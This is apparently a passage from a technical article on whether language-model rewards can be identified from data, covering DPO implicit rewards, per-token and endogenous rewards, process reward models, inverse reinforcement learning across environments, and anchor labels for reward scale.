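$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(I_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-I_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

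In the example, people who follow the outcome rewards prefer aa to ba 69% of the time and aa to bb 95% of the time. A model that matches the percentages for every pair must give the four responses probabilities of 0.40, 0.40, 0.18 and 0.02, so DPO with unlimited data recovers the policy we started from.

Each training step raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The step is weighted by how badly the current implicit rewards rank the pair. The weight is 0.95 when they favour the wrong response by 3 and 0.05 when they favour the right one by 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

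They call two outcome rewards equivalent if they differ only by a prompt constant. The paper's main theorem says that every such class contains the implicit reward of some policy. To find it, take any reward in the class and subtract its own $\beta\log Z(x)$. The new reward $R'$ satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(R'(x,y)/\beta\big)=1,$$

so the terms of this sum form a probability distribution over responses, and $R'$ is $\beta$ times the log ratio of that distribution to the reference. No other member of the class qualifies, because adding a constant $c$ to $R'$ would multiply the sum by $e^{c/\beta}$.

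Restricting the reward to log ratios therefore loses no information that comparisons within a prompt could provide. The restriction sets the prompt constant by convention, so an implicit reward of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better.

### From responses to tokens

DPO's derivation treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues repeated it in 2024 for the token-append process, with a preference model that depends on the sum of per-token rewards. Writing each reward in terms of $Q^*$ and adding up along the response gives

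$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_0)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The value of the prompt, $V^*(s_0)$, now replaces $\beta\log Z(x)$ and cancels in the same way. The loss and the training are the same as above, since the log of a product is a sum of logs. The equivalence classes are larger, however, because two per-token rewards now count as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping. The log ratio of each token represents the class.

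*From r to Q* concludes that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any per-token reward, as long as the compared responses start from the same prompt and run to the end. Someone who invented a per-token reward, generated unlimited preferences from it and ran DPO would recover the optimal policy and its advantages, but not the original reward.

The paper also proves that rewards and optimal $Q$ functions correspond one to one in the token-append process. Blondel and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards and logits.

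This picks out one reward only for a given table of logits. Shifting all the logits by the same amount changes the $Q$ function and the reward but not the policy, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, so the result does not prove that a language model contains one definite per-token reward. The DPO loss depends on the model only through its probabilities, so the data do not constrain the size of the shift. The level of the logits is instead determined by initialisation, the network's architecture and the path of training.

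The choice of normalisation explains why the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses often both fall during DPO while the gap between them grows. The average implicit reward over the reference policy's own choices equals minus $\beta$ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it starts at zero and must become negative once the model departs from the reference. In the example, the average for the first token is halfway between 0.47 and −0.92, or −0.22. Engineers often prepare the reference policy by fine-tuning it on the preferred responses, and those responses' implicit rewards should then fall too. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the average showed little trend and the preferred responses stayed above zero. A falling average therefore does not show that the model has learned to treat good answers as bad, because the level of the rewards is set by convention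 and only the gaps between them carry information.

Some uses of per-token rewards don't depend on the normalisation. Suppose a search program extends several partial responses at once and chooses which to keep by adding the rewards so far to the matching soft value of the text reached. The potentials then cancel, and with the penalty counted in the objective, the ranking reduces to the model's own log probabilities. *From r to Q* tested search by likelihood on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, which the paper takes as a sign of over-optimising an imperfect reward.

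### Rewards read out of imitation

Preference data are not the only source of implicit rewards. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, extract what they call an *endogenous reward* from any model trained to predict the next token. They start from a method of inverse reinforcement learning that looks for the $Q$ function under which the demonstrations are most likely. For each demonstrated token it maximises

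$$Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the temperature. This expression is $\alpha$ times the log probability of the token when the policy is a softmax of $Q$, so maximising it is the same as ordinary next-token training. The trained model's logits are therefore a solution, and subtracting the value of the next text gives the reward

$$\hat r(s_t,a_t)=\alpha\log\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1}).$$

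The logits are one of many solutions, because shifting them all by the same amount changes both terms of the objective equally. Li and colleagues keep the logits at the level the model gives them. Over a complete response, the values cancel and the total reward is $\alpha\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$ plus a term for the prompt. The formula has no reference policy, so anything that makes a response common in the training data raises its reward.

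Nobody could approximate the true per-token reward even with full knowledge of the expert's policy, so the guarantee for the endogenous reward covers comparisons of whole responses instead. If the demonstrations come from a soft-optimal expert and the model's log probabilities are never off by more than $\varepsilon$ per token, the preference probabilities implied by the endogenous reward are within $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$ of the true ones, where $H$ is the response length. This bound grows in proportion to response length. With $\alpha=1$, responses of 100 tokens and log probabilities accurate to within 0.01, it allows an error of 50 percentage points.

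In practice the totals do better than that. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, the endogenous reward of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was right 70.2% of the time. The best of the four purpose-trained reward models in the comparison scored 70.1%, and the best alternative that needed no training scored 64.6%. Accuracy varied widely by category, from 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat to 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where random guessing would score 50%.

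Li and colleagues also trained a mathematics model on its own endogenous reward, which raised its average on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. With an entropy bonus at temperature $\alpha$, the soft-optimal policy for the endogenous reward is the original model, so training would change nothing. Their theory omits the bonus and their experiment uses only a light penalty, so the optimum moves towards responses that were already most likely under the original model. In the two-token example, a model trained this way would almost always start with a. This helps when wrong answers vary and the right answer is the most common one. Li and colleagues warn that the same process could amplify biases from the training data.

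Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, take the objection further. They argue that the endogenous reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it follows, a problem they call *mimetic bias*. To correct it, they sample several solutions, keep those that pass a final check, and add a shaping term that favours texts where the current policy agrees with the surviving solutions. They report accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% above endogenous baselines. However, shaping with a fixed potential can't correct a biased objective, because it leaves the optimum unchanged. *LC-ERD* differs in that its potential changes with the policy and a separate loss pulls the logits towards those of the checked solutions. Any lasting change in which answers the model prefers has to come from these two differences and from the check, which adds information that likelihood lacks.

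Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, start from the same equivalence between next-token training and inverse reinforcement learning but make different choices. They drop the value terms, which leaves $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and stays within the equivalence class. Because summed log probabilities tend to favour short responses, they subtract the log probability under an earlier version of the same model, saved halfway through fine-tuning:

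$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{final}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{halfway}}(a\mid s).$$

Besides normalising, the subtraction changes each response's total reward, unless the halfway model gives every response the same probability. The new total measures how much more likely the response became in the second half of training, rather than how likely it is. This is equivalent to assuming a different reference policy in the earlier formulas.

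### Same optimum, different learning

Dividing a fixed total reward differently among the tokens can't change the soft-optimal policy, but it can change how quickly training reaches it. REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm, samples a response and then adjusts the probability of each token in proportion to the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. A different division shifts this sum by an amount that depends on the text so far but not on the token chosen next. The shift has no effect when averaged over the possible next tokens, because their probabilities must sum to one, but it adds or removes noise in a finite sample.

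In the example, the two continuations after *a* are equally good. With all the reward on the last token, the algorithm receives 0.47 after either one and makes whichever it sampled more likely. These adjustments cancel only over many samples. With log ratios as the per-token rewards, it receives 0 and doesn't change either token's probability.

*Beyond Imitation* compares the two divisions. Four pretrained models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, first learned from 100,000 demonstrations. Each then trained further with REINFORCE, either on the token-level rewards above or on their sum, delivered at the end token. GPT-4o judged the results against the models as they were before REINFORCE.

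| Model | Token-level rewards: win rate on three benchmarks | Same total at the end: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6, 62.5, 62.7 | 57.9, 60.3, 60.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3, 55.2, 59.8 | 55.9, 54.6, 54.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0, 60.7, 59.3 | 46.6, 49.8, 47.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7, 58.9, 66.8 | 65.6, 58.0, 64.5 |

Token-level rewards beat the end-only version every time, usually by a few points. On Mistral, the end-only version did worse than the model it started from. All four models used the same training settings, so tuning them for Mistral might have narrowed that gap. Putting the value terms back lowered performance by 2 to 9 points, which *Beyond Imitation* attributes to noisy values. Removing the halfway model did more harm, leaving win rates between 40% and 51%. That last result reflects the objective rather than how the reward is divided among tokens, because the halfway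 model affects the total rewards.

An ordinary reward model can also supply token rewards. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores the response after every token and gives each token the change in score. The changes add up to the final score minus the score of the bare prompt, so the optimum stays the same. This is close to using the end token as an anchor, but RED doesn't append an end token to the partial texts. RED consistently improved on end-only rewards in tests with three language models. A rival method that divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights did worse on question answering than leaving all the reward at the end. Spreading out the reward therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, and a misleading division can slow learning.

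All of this assumes that rewards are not discounted. With a per-token discount factor below 1, later potentials no longer cancel earlier ones, and even the ranking of complete responses can depend on the normalisation. Suppose the second token's reward is multiplied by 0.95 and the rewards come from the logits in the first table. Adding 20 to both logits after a doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it lowers the discounted totals of aa and ab by 1, which puts them behind ba. According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the specification of the endogenous reward includes a decay factor of 0.95, so this is a practical concern. *Beyond Imitation* tried factors from 0.93 to 1 and got the best results without discounting.

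### Whether token scores locate errors

A useful token score should drop where a mistake occurs. A reward given only at the end of the response can't do this, but the log ratio could, because it is an advantage. It measures how much each token changes the response's prospects, assuming the soft-optimal policy generates the rest.

Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post and changed two details. The user had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars, was offered 38,000, and wondered whether to negotiate. The altered summary said that the offer was 250,000 dollars and that the entry-level job was a management position. The implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model changed at both false details and hardly changed elsewhere. *Beyond Imitation* gives a similar example, in which the correct factor of 1.2 in an overtime pay calculation was replaced with 2.2. The wrong digit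 received a low reward. These examples were chosen as illustrations, and Rafailov and colleagues describe theirs as qualitative.

Such scores may not be reliable in general, for two reasons. First, even unlimited data don't determine the normalisation. Adopting the log ratio settles this, because the complete policy fixes every log ratio. Second, real data don't fix the complete policy, because preferences and outcome labels constrain only sums over whole responses, and only for the responses that someone labelled.

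Suppose the only comparison in the data is between aa and bb, and people prefer aa 95% of the time. This tells us that the total for aa exceeds the total for bb by 3.00. Here are three policies that fit:

| Policy | First a | First b | a after a | b after b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original one | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Differs from the reference only in the first token | 0.64 | −2.35 | 0 | 0 |
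| Differs from the reference only in the second token | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | −2.53 |

All the entries are log ratios, so they share the same normalisation. But the second policy assigns the whole penalty for bb to its first token, and the third assigns it to the second token. Comparisons that also involved ab and ba would rule out the wrong policies. Real responses have a vast number of alternatives, and how the reward is divided among tokens depends mostly on how the network generalises.

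Gao and colleagues call token scores obtained this way "weakly identified". They study *process reward models*, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. An *implicit* process reward model is trained without step labels, so that the sum of the log ratios predicts whether the final answer is correct. The log ratios within each step are then used as that step's score. Their training data contain one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, much like the single comparison of aa with bb.

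Their alternative trains on every *prefix*, meaning the solution up to some token. The average log ratio up to that token must exceed a margin if the solution went on to succeed, and fall below minus the margin if it failed. The labels are the same as before, but they now constrain the running total at every token instead of only at the end. The target is now the chance that the model which generated the solutions would succeed from that point, which can differ from the soft value under an optimal policy. A prefix that contains an error still counts as successful if the model later recovers.

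ProcessBench tests whether a score can find the faulty step in a piece of mathematical reasoning. Gao and colleagues report average F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy and run from 0 to 100. The table also includes Q-RM, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as a separate model trained to output token-level $Q$ values from preference data.

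| Base model | DPO log ratios | Implicit process reward | Prefix training | Q-RM | Endogenous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 28.8 |

Prefix training did best on all four models, although its lead over DPO shrank from 11.3 points on the smallest Qwen model to 3.2 on the larger one. Only total scores matter when choosing among complete solutions, and there the first three methods were level. When their scores were used to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from the larger Qwen model, accuracy was 46.7%, 46.7% and 46.8%. As the aa and bb example suggests, scores can agree on whole solutions but differ on where one went wrong.

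The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The training solutions were divided into labelled steps such as "assess" and "verify", while ProcessBench uses a different format. Some of the older methods' failures may come from the unfamiliar format, and Gao and colleagues cite work by Razin and others suggesting that log-ratio rewards depend on superficial wording. Scores also fall when each step is judged by the running total up to its end, as in earlier work, instead of by its own tokens. Prefix training drops from 39.1 to 32.1 and DPO from 27.8 to 23.2.

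Single tokens remain hard to judge even after prefix training. Gao and colleagues took 2,500 possible next tokens at random points in solutions and had the model finish the solution from each one. The running total moderately predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The change in score at the token itself had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. They consider this unsurprising, since one token seldom decides a long solution, and they use the change as a local training signal rather than an estimate of the token's value.

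People who want to explain a response rather than train on it can often avoid choosing a normalisation by measuring how the outcome reward changes when a token is replaced. In the two-token example, changing the first token of bb to a raises the outcome reward by 3.00, and changing the second raises it by 2.20. These figures are the same under all four normalisations because they compare complete responses. Someone comparing the log ratios for bb, −0.92 and −1.61, might instead have concluded that the second token lowered the reward more.

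## Add data that separates the remaining rewards

A normalisation selects one reward by convention. To find out which reward produced the data, an analyst needs new observations for which the remaining candidates make different predictions.

The commuter's choices after the bus is rerouted help separate the rewards for the rides from those for the walks. Both rides now end at the station, so the choice depends only on the rides. If the commuter now takes the train half the time, the rides are equally good, and the whole gap of 1.39 between the old routes came from the walks. The analyst still can't tell whether the commuter likes both rides or dislikes both, because adding the same amount to both rides' rewards wouldn't change the commuter's choices before or after the rerouting.

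### One reward in two environments

Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues covers the general case. Two soft-optimal agents share a reward and a temperature, but have different discount factors, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, or different transition rules, $P_1$ and $P_2$. Each policy expresses the reward in terms of that agent's unknown values. Setting the two expressions equal gives, for every state and action,

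$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\pi_2(a\mid s)}=V_2(s)-V_1(s)+\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)V_1(s')-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)V_2(s').$$

The analyst knows the left side. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknown values. As usual, a constant added to the reward changes neither policy. Cao and colleagues call the pair *value-distinguishing* if the equation

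$$w_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)w_1(s')=w_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)w_2(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only when $w_1$ or $w_2$ is constant. The two policies then determine the reward up to one constant, or else show that no single reward fits both agents.

That condition is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent rank test. The test uses a matrix made by stacking the blocks $\big(I-\gamma_1P_{1,a}\;\;\;I-\gamma_2P_{2,a}\big)$, one for each action $a$, where $P_{i,a}$ is agent $i$'s transition matrix for that action. With $n$ states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2n-1$. With three agents, the required rank is $3n-1$. In 100 randomly generated two-agent problems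 with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, so the reward was identifiable up to a constant in every one.

Some environments fail the test however many agents the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous variable*, one that evolves independently of the actions and of the rest of the state. In one of their experiments, wind pushes an agent around a grid. A bonus for being in a north wind wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, since the agent can't affect the wind. The recovered reward may still transfer to a new environment, meaning that it produces the optimal policy there. In the wind experiment, after four agents had acted under different wind distributions, observing more agents added nothing, and the recovered reward transferred to a new distribution. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward transfers exactly when observing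 an agent in the new environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further.

Assumptions about the reward's form can also substitute for data. Their model of a firm's investment decisions has 400 states and an exogenous productivity shock, and its matrix has rank 552 instead of the required 799. Once they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, data from two agents is enough to recover it exactly.

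With imperfect data, passing the rank test does not guarantee that the learned reward will transfer to other environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, one of which carries a reward of 1. In one environment the agent's actions don't affect where it goes, and in the other they have a tiny effect. The pair passes the test, but both agents behave almost at random, so the negative of the true reward fits the data almost as well as the true reward. An agent trained on that negative reward does badly in environments where actions have more effect. The paper therefore measures how different the two transition rules are, using the angles between the corresponding sets of shaping changes, and proves that the learned reward is transferable when the rules are sufficiently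 different.

### Choosing what the agent faces

An experimenter who can design the environments needs few of them, even if the agent is a strict optimiser whose choices don't show how strongly it prefers one option to another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that depend only on the state. Their method first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament in which the agent chooses between pairs of states. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent shows where the state's reward lies between the two extremes. For $n$ states and an error of $\varepsilon$, this takes on the order of $\log(n/\varepsilon)$ environments, because one environment can test many states at once.

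The result determines the reward except for its unit and zero point. Amin and Singh call this remaining ambiguity *representational*, because no behaviour in any environment depends on it. They call all other ambiguity *experimental*, because another experiment could remove it. For example, a mouse that always takes the shortest path to food may or may not also value a toy on that path. Moving a wall so that the shortest path no longer passes the toy can show whether it does.

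*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) lets the experimenter add a known reward to the agent's own. If a state becomes worth entering once the added reward exceeds 0.3, the agent's own reward for that state is −0.3. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values, so ten demonstrations narrow a range of width 2 to about 0.002.

They also consider an experimenter who can change the bonuses but not the environment. If some change to the reward would earn every policy the same extra amount, no choice of bonuses can reveal whether the agent's reward includes that change.

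### What remains possible when text only grows

Text has only one transition rule, so an analyst can't compare behavior under two different rules. Amin and Singh's gambles are also unavailable, because the result of every token is certain. Forbidding some tokens changes the available actions, but the remaining responses keep the same total rewards.

Without discounting, the soft-optimal policy depends on the per-token rewards only through their sum, whatever the temperature and reference policy. Training another policy on the same reward with a different temperature, reference policy or mix of prompts therefore can't show how the total divides among the tokens. A different reference policy may still help in practice by producing responses that the old one almost never wrote.

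Adding known bonuses doesn't separate the remaining rewards, for the reason Amin and colleagues give. In the two-token example, the outcome rewards of aa and ba are 0.47 and −0.33. A strict optimiser restricted to these two responses would switch to ba once the bonus for ba exceeded 0.80, which would reveal the gap between their rewards. But moving reward from the second token to the first leaves every policy's total unchanged, with or without a bonus.

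The prompt behaves like an exogenous variable, because nothing the model writes can change it. So adding more agents won't reveal the prompt constant either.

### Two agents with different discount factors

Discounting makes the timing of rewards matter. We can see this by giving each of the three divisions of the reward from the two-token example to a second agent with $\gamma=0.5$. The discount applies to both the reward and the departure penalty, as in Cao and colleagues' setting.

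| Division of the reward | Starts with a, $\gamma=1$ | Starts with a, $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| All on the second token | 80% | 67% |
| Mostly on the first token | 80% | 75% |
| Penalty for starting with a | 80% | 4% |

In the last row, a gives an immediate reward of −5 and leads to a text with a value of 5.47. The undiscounted agent accepts this, but the other agent counts only half of the later gain.

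Cao and colleagues' equations show how much such a pair reveals in general. Suppose that both agents use the same reference policy and temperature, that the analyst knows their discount factors, and that they can choose the end token after any text. Write $L_i(s,u)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(u\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u\mid s)}$ for agent $i$'s log ratio. Nothing follows the end token, so the reward for ending at $s$ is

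$$r(s,\text{end})=L_1(s,\text{end})+V_1(s)=L_2(s,\text{end})+V_2(s).$$

The end-token probabilities therefore give the difference between the agents' values at every text:

$$D(s)=V_1(s)-V_2(s)=L_2(s,\text{end})-L_1(s,\text{end}).$$

For any other token $u$, the shared reward satisfies

$$r(s,u)=L_1(s,u)+V_1(s)-\gamma_1V_1(su)=L_2(s,u)+V_2(s)-\gamma_2V_2(su),$$

which rearranges to

$$\gamma_1V_1(su)-\gamma_2V_2(su)=L_1(s,u)-L_2(s,u)+D(s).$$

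The analyst now has two equations for the two values at $su$. Substituting $V_2(su)=V_1(su)-D(su)$ gives

$$V_1(su)=\frac{L_1(s,u)-L_2(s,u)+D(s)-\gamma_2D(su)}{\gamma_1-\gamma_2}.$$

Everything on the right is observable, so this determines the value of every text except the bare prompt, which no token leads to. Substituting these values into the reward equation gives the exact reward of every token after the first. The rewards of the possible first tokens, including an immediate end token, all contain the unknown $V_1(x)$, so the analyst knows them only up to one shared constant, the prompt constant. The same conclusion holds if the agents discount the reward but not the penalty.

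Rolland and colleagues' test gives the same result. For two agents in the same environment, it reduces to checking whether the stacked differences between the transition matrices of different actions have rank $n-1$. With one prompt, a state for each text and an absorbing state after the end token, the rank is only $n-2$ because no action leads to the prompt.

This derivation needs the end token. In the table above, both agents have to write exactly two tokens, so adding 5 to all four second-token rewards would change neither agent's behaviour. We can therefore learn only the difference between the values of "a" and "b" from their behaviour. If the agents could stop earlier, the extra 5 would make them stop early less often.

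Even with the end token, the calculation is sensitive to errors because it divides by $\gamma_1-\gamma_2$. With discount factors of 1 and 0.95, an error of 0.1 in one log ratio can cause an error of 2 in a value.

Such pairs of agents are also rare, because nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor to 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). One of the closest approximations is in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues trained models with and without discounting to see whether it would shorten their reasoning, and it did, with no loss of accuracy. However, they discounted only the reward for correctness, not the one for formatting, and counted only reasoning tokens. Their reference policy also changed during training, whereas the derivation needs a fixed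 one. They had also written the reward themselves, so they already knew it.

People discount the future at different rates, which an analyst rarely knows. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share a reward but have unknown discount factors, and note that not knowing the discount factors enlarges the set of rewards that fit.

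### Judgements of parts of a response

Asking about the parts directly is more practical. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on noisy comparisons of fragments applies, but it assumes that the annotator adds up the rewards inside each fragment and ignores what the fragment leads to.

Few people would judge a fragment by its immediate reward alone. Suppose an annotator compares "a" with "b" as the first token of the two-token example and follows the Bradley–Terry rule with $\beta=1$. An annotator who counts only immediate reward would prefer "a" 50% of the time if all the reward is on the second token, 69% if most of it is on the first, and 0.03% if there is a penalty for starting with "a". These answers would distinguish the three divisions of the reward. But an annotator who asks which opening is more promising would include the value of what follows and prefer "a" 80% of the time in all three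 cases, so their answers would add no information beyond what was already known from the policy.

Labels on reasoning steps raise the same problem. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) collects two labels for each step. The first is a language model's judgment of whether the step is correct. The second is the share of completions that reach the right answer when a model completes the solution several times from that point.

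The share of successes can't separate the remaining rewards, because it depends only on which complete solutions are correct and how likely the model is to write each one, not on how the reward is divided among the steps. It therefore varies with which model finishes the solution. A correct but difficult opening might succeed 90% of the time with one model and 30% with another. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) objects to labels based on this share because the correctness of a step shouldn't depend on the policy that continues from it.

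Labels on individual steps can help if the same reward drives both these labels and the judgements of whole responses. Suppose annotators mark a step correct with probability $\sigma(r-\tau)$, where $r$ is the step's reward and $\tau$ is their standard for calling a step correct. If 90% of them accept a step, its reward exceeds $\tau$ by 2.20. The labels then determine each step's reward up to the unknown $\tau$, which adds the same amount to every step. This amount matters when solutions have different numbers of steps, but comparisons of complete solutions to the same problem can determine it because they reveal the totals.

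Those totals can also be used to check the assumption. If no value of $\tau$ makes the step rewards add up to the right differences between solutions, the labels don't measure how the outcome reward is divided among the steps. This is likely if the outcome reward depends only on the final answer, because a solution with two errors that cancel would then earn the full reward despite its bad steps.

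After a mistake, it may be unclear what counts as a correct step. If step 3 of a solution contains a misread price and step 4 adds up the bill properly, an annotator could reasonably label step 4 right or wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this by labelling the solution so far instead of the single step, so every step after an error is also labelled wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly records only the position of the first error. Such labels show where the solution first went wrong, but they don't determine the rewards of any later steps.

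They do still say more about location than the implicit process reward models described earlier, which learn from final answers alone.

Asking how good an unfinished text is so far is vaguer, because annotators can interpret the question in different ways. One might report the reward earned up to that point. Subtracting the answer for one text from the answer for the same text with one more token would then give that token's reward. In the example, the running total at "a" is 0, 0.47 or −5, depending on the division. Another annotator might imagine that the response stopped there, which gives the outcome reward of a short response and no information about the division. A third might predict how the finished response will turn out. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explicitly uses this last interpretation, defining the quality of a partial solution as the probability that it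 leads to a correct answer. This probability is useful for deciding which partial solution to continue, but it is again a value, not a reward.

### Levels and scales

The prompt constant has no effect on training, but it matters when someone compares rewards across prompts, for instance to find the hundred worst answers from a day and send them to a human reviewer.

Absolute ratings can show how rewards compare across prompts. If annotators give a medical answer 8 out of 10 and a poem 5, the medical answer has the higher reward, provided they apply one standard to both. If they instead rate each answer relative to others for the same prompt, the ratings give only the reward differences within each prompt, which comparisons would also have given.

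Annotators can compare responses to different prompts without using a numerical scale. If they prefer a medical answer to a poem 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model with a known temperature of 1 implies that the medical answer's reward is 1 higher. This fixes the difference between the two prompts' constants, and so the reward difference between any answer to one prompt and any answer to the other. Linking 1,000 prompts takes at least 999 such pairs and leaves one unknown constant shared by the whole collection. Annotators must judge how well each response answers its own prompt, which may be hard if they care more about medicine than poetry.

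Scale is a separate difficulty. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the amount of noise in people's judgements, so when annotators disagree, it can only conclude that the rewards are close. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use a Gaussian model that can also represent disagreement about a single response. Each response has a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

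$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2+s(x,y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The extra flexibility adds ambiguity. The probabilities stay the same if one adds a constant to every mean, or multiplies all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number (their Proposition 1). For example, a 60–40 split fits means 0.36 apart with standard deviations of 1, or means 3.6 apart with standard deviations of 10. When each comparison involves only one prompt, the constant and the multiplier can also differ from prompt to prompt.

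The remedy is to ask whether each response clears two fixed quality thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$. Fang and colleagues call the answers *anchor labels*. (These are unrelated to the anchor actions that economists use.) If a response clears threshold $k$ with probability $q_k$, let $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that clears the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If it cleared the lower one 98% of the time, the mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would fall to 1. This calculation uses each response separately, so it also determines the prompt constant and any scale that varies between prompts. With unlimited data, the comparisons are unnecessary.

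Existing preference datasets seldom contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They scored each response with an existing reward model or a language model judge, and set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the scores. The level and scale they recover therefore come from the scorer. If the scorer was trained only on comparisons within prompts, its level across prompts is arbitrary, and the anchor labels are arbitrary in the same way.

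In simulations, the anchored model recovered both the means and the variances, while models trained only on preferences did not. Fang and colleagues also trained reward models on four real datasets whose annotators often disagreed. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the MultiPref dataset reached 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench with Bradley–Terry, 73.2% with the Gaussian model without anchors, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. The benefit was less consistent on another test, PPE-P, where one anchored version scored 58.2%, against 59.3% for Bradley–Terry.

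These accuracy gains probably come from the additional information about quality that the scorer provides. They can't come from fixing the level or the scale, because accuracy depends on which of two responses has the higher mean, and neither change in Proposition 1 affects that. Scale does matter in reinforcement learning, where it determines how heavily the reward is weighted relative to the departure penalty. There, the anchored models held up throughout training, while the unanchored Gaussian model soon deteriorated as the policy learned to exploit its errors.

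The table summarises what each kind of data adds for text, assuming unlimited data. There is no discounting except in the row that introduces a second discount factor.

| Data added | Ambiguity removed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Another temperature, reference policy or mix of prompts | None about the division among tokens | The reward stays the same |
| An agent with a different discount factor | The division among tokens; the prompt constant remains | Known discount factors; end token always available |
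| Noisy comparisons of fragments | The division among tokens | Annotators count only the reward inside each fragment |
| Correctness of each step | The division among steps, up to one amount per step | The same reward drives step labels and outcomes |
| Position of the first error | Where the solution first loses reward | Annotators agree on what counts as an error |
| Chance of success from unfinished text | None about the division | Known continuing policy |
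| Reward earned so far in unfinished text | The division among tokens | Annotators ignore what may follow |
| Absolute ratings of complete responses | The prompt constant | One standard for all prompts |
| Comparisons across prompts | Differences between prompt constants | Annotators judge the answers, not the topics |
| Two anchor labels per response | The prompt constant, the scale and the amount of disagreement | Gaussian model; the same thresholds for all prompts |

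## Check which responses the data cover

Most of the results so far assume unlimited data, which is a strong assumption for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt has $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. A million comparisons for that prompt would cover at most two million of them.

Nearly all of these responses are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for the data to cover. Even if only two tokens made sense at each step, there would be $2^{100}$ sensible responses, or about $10^{30}$.

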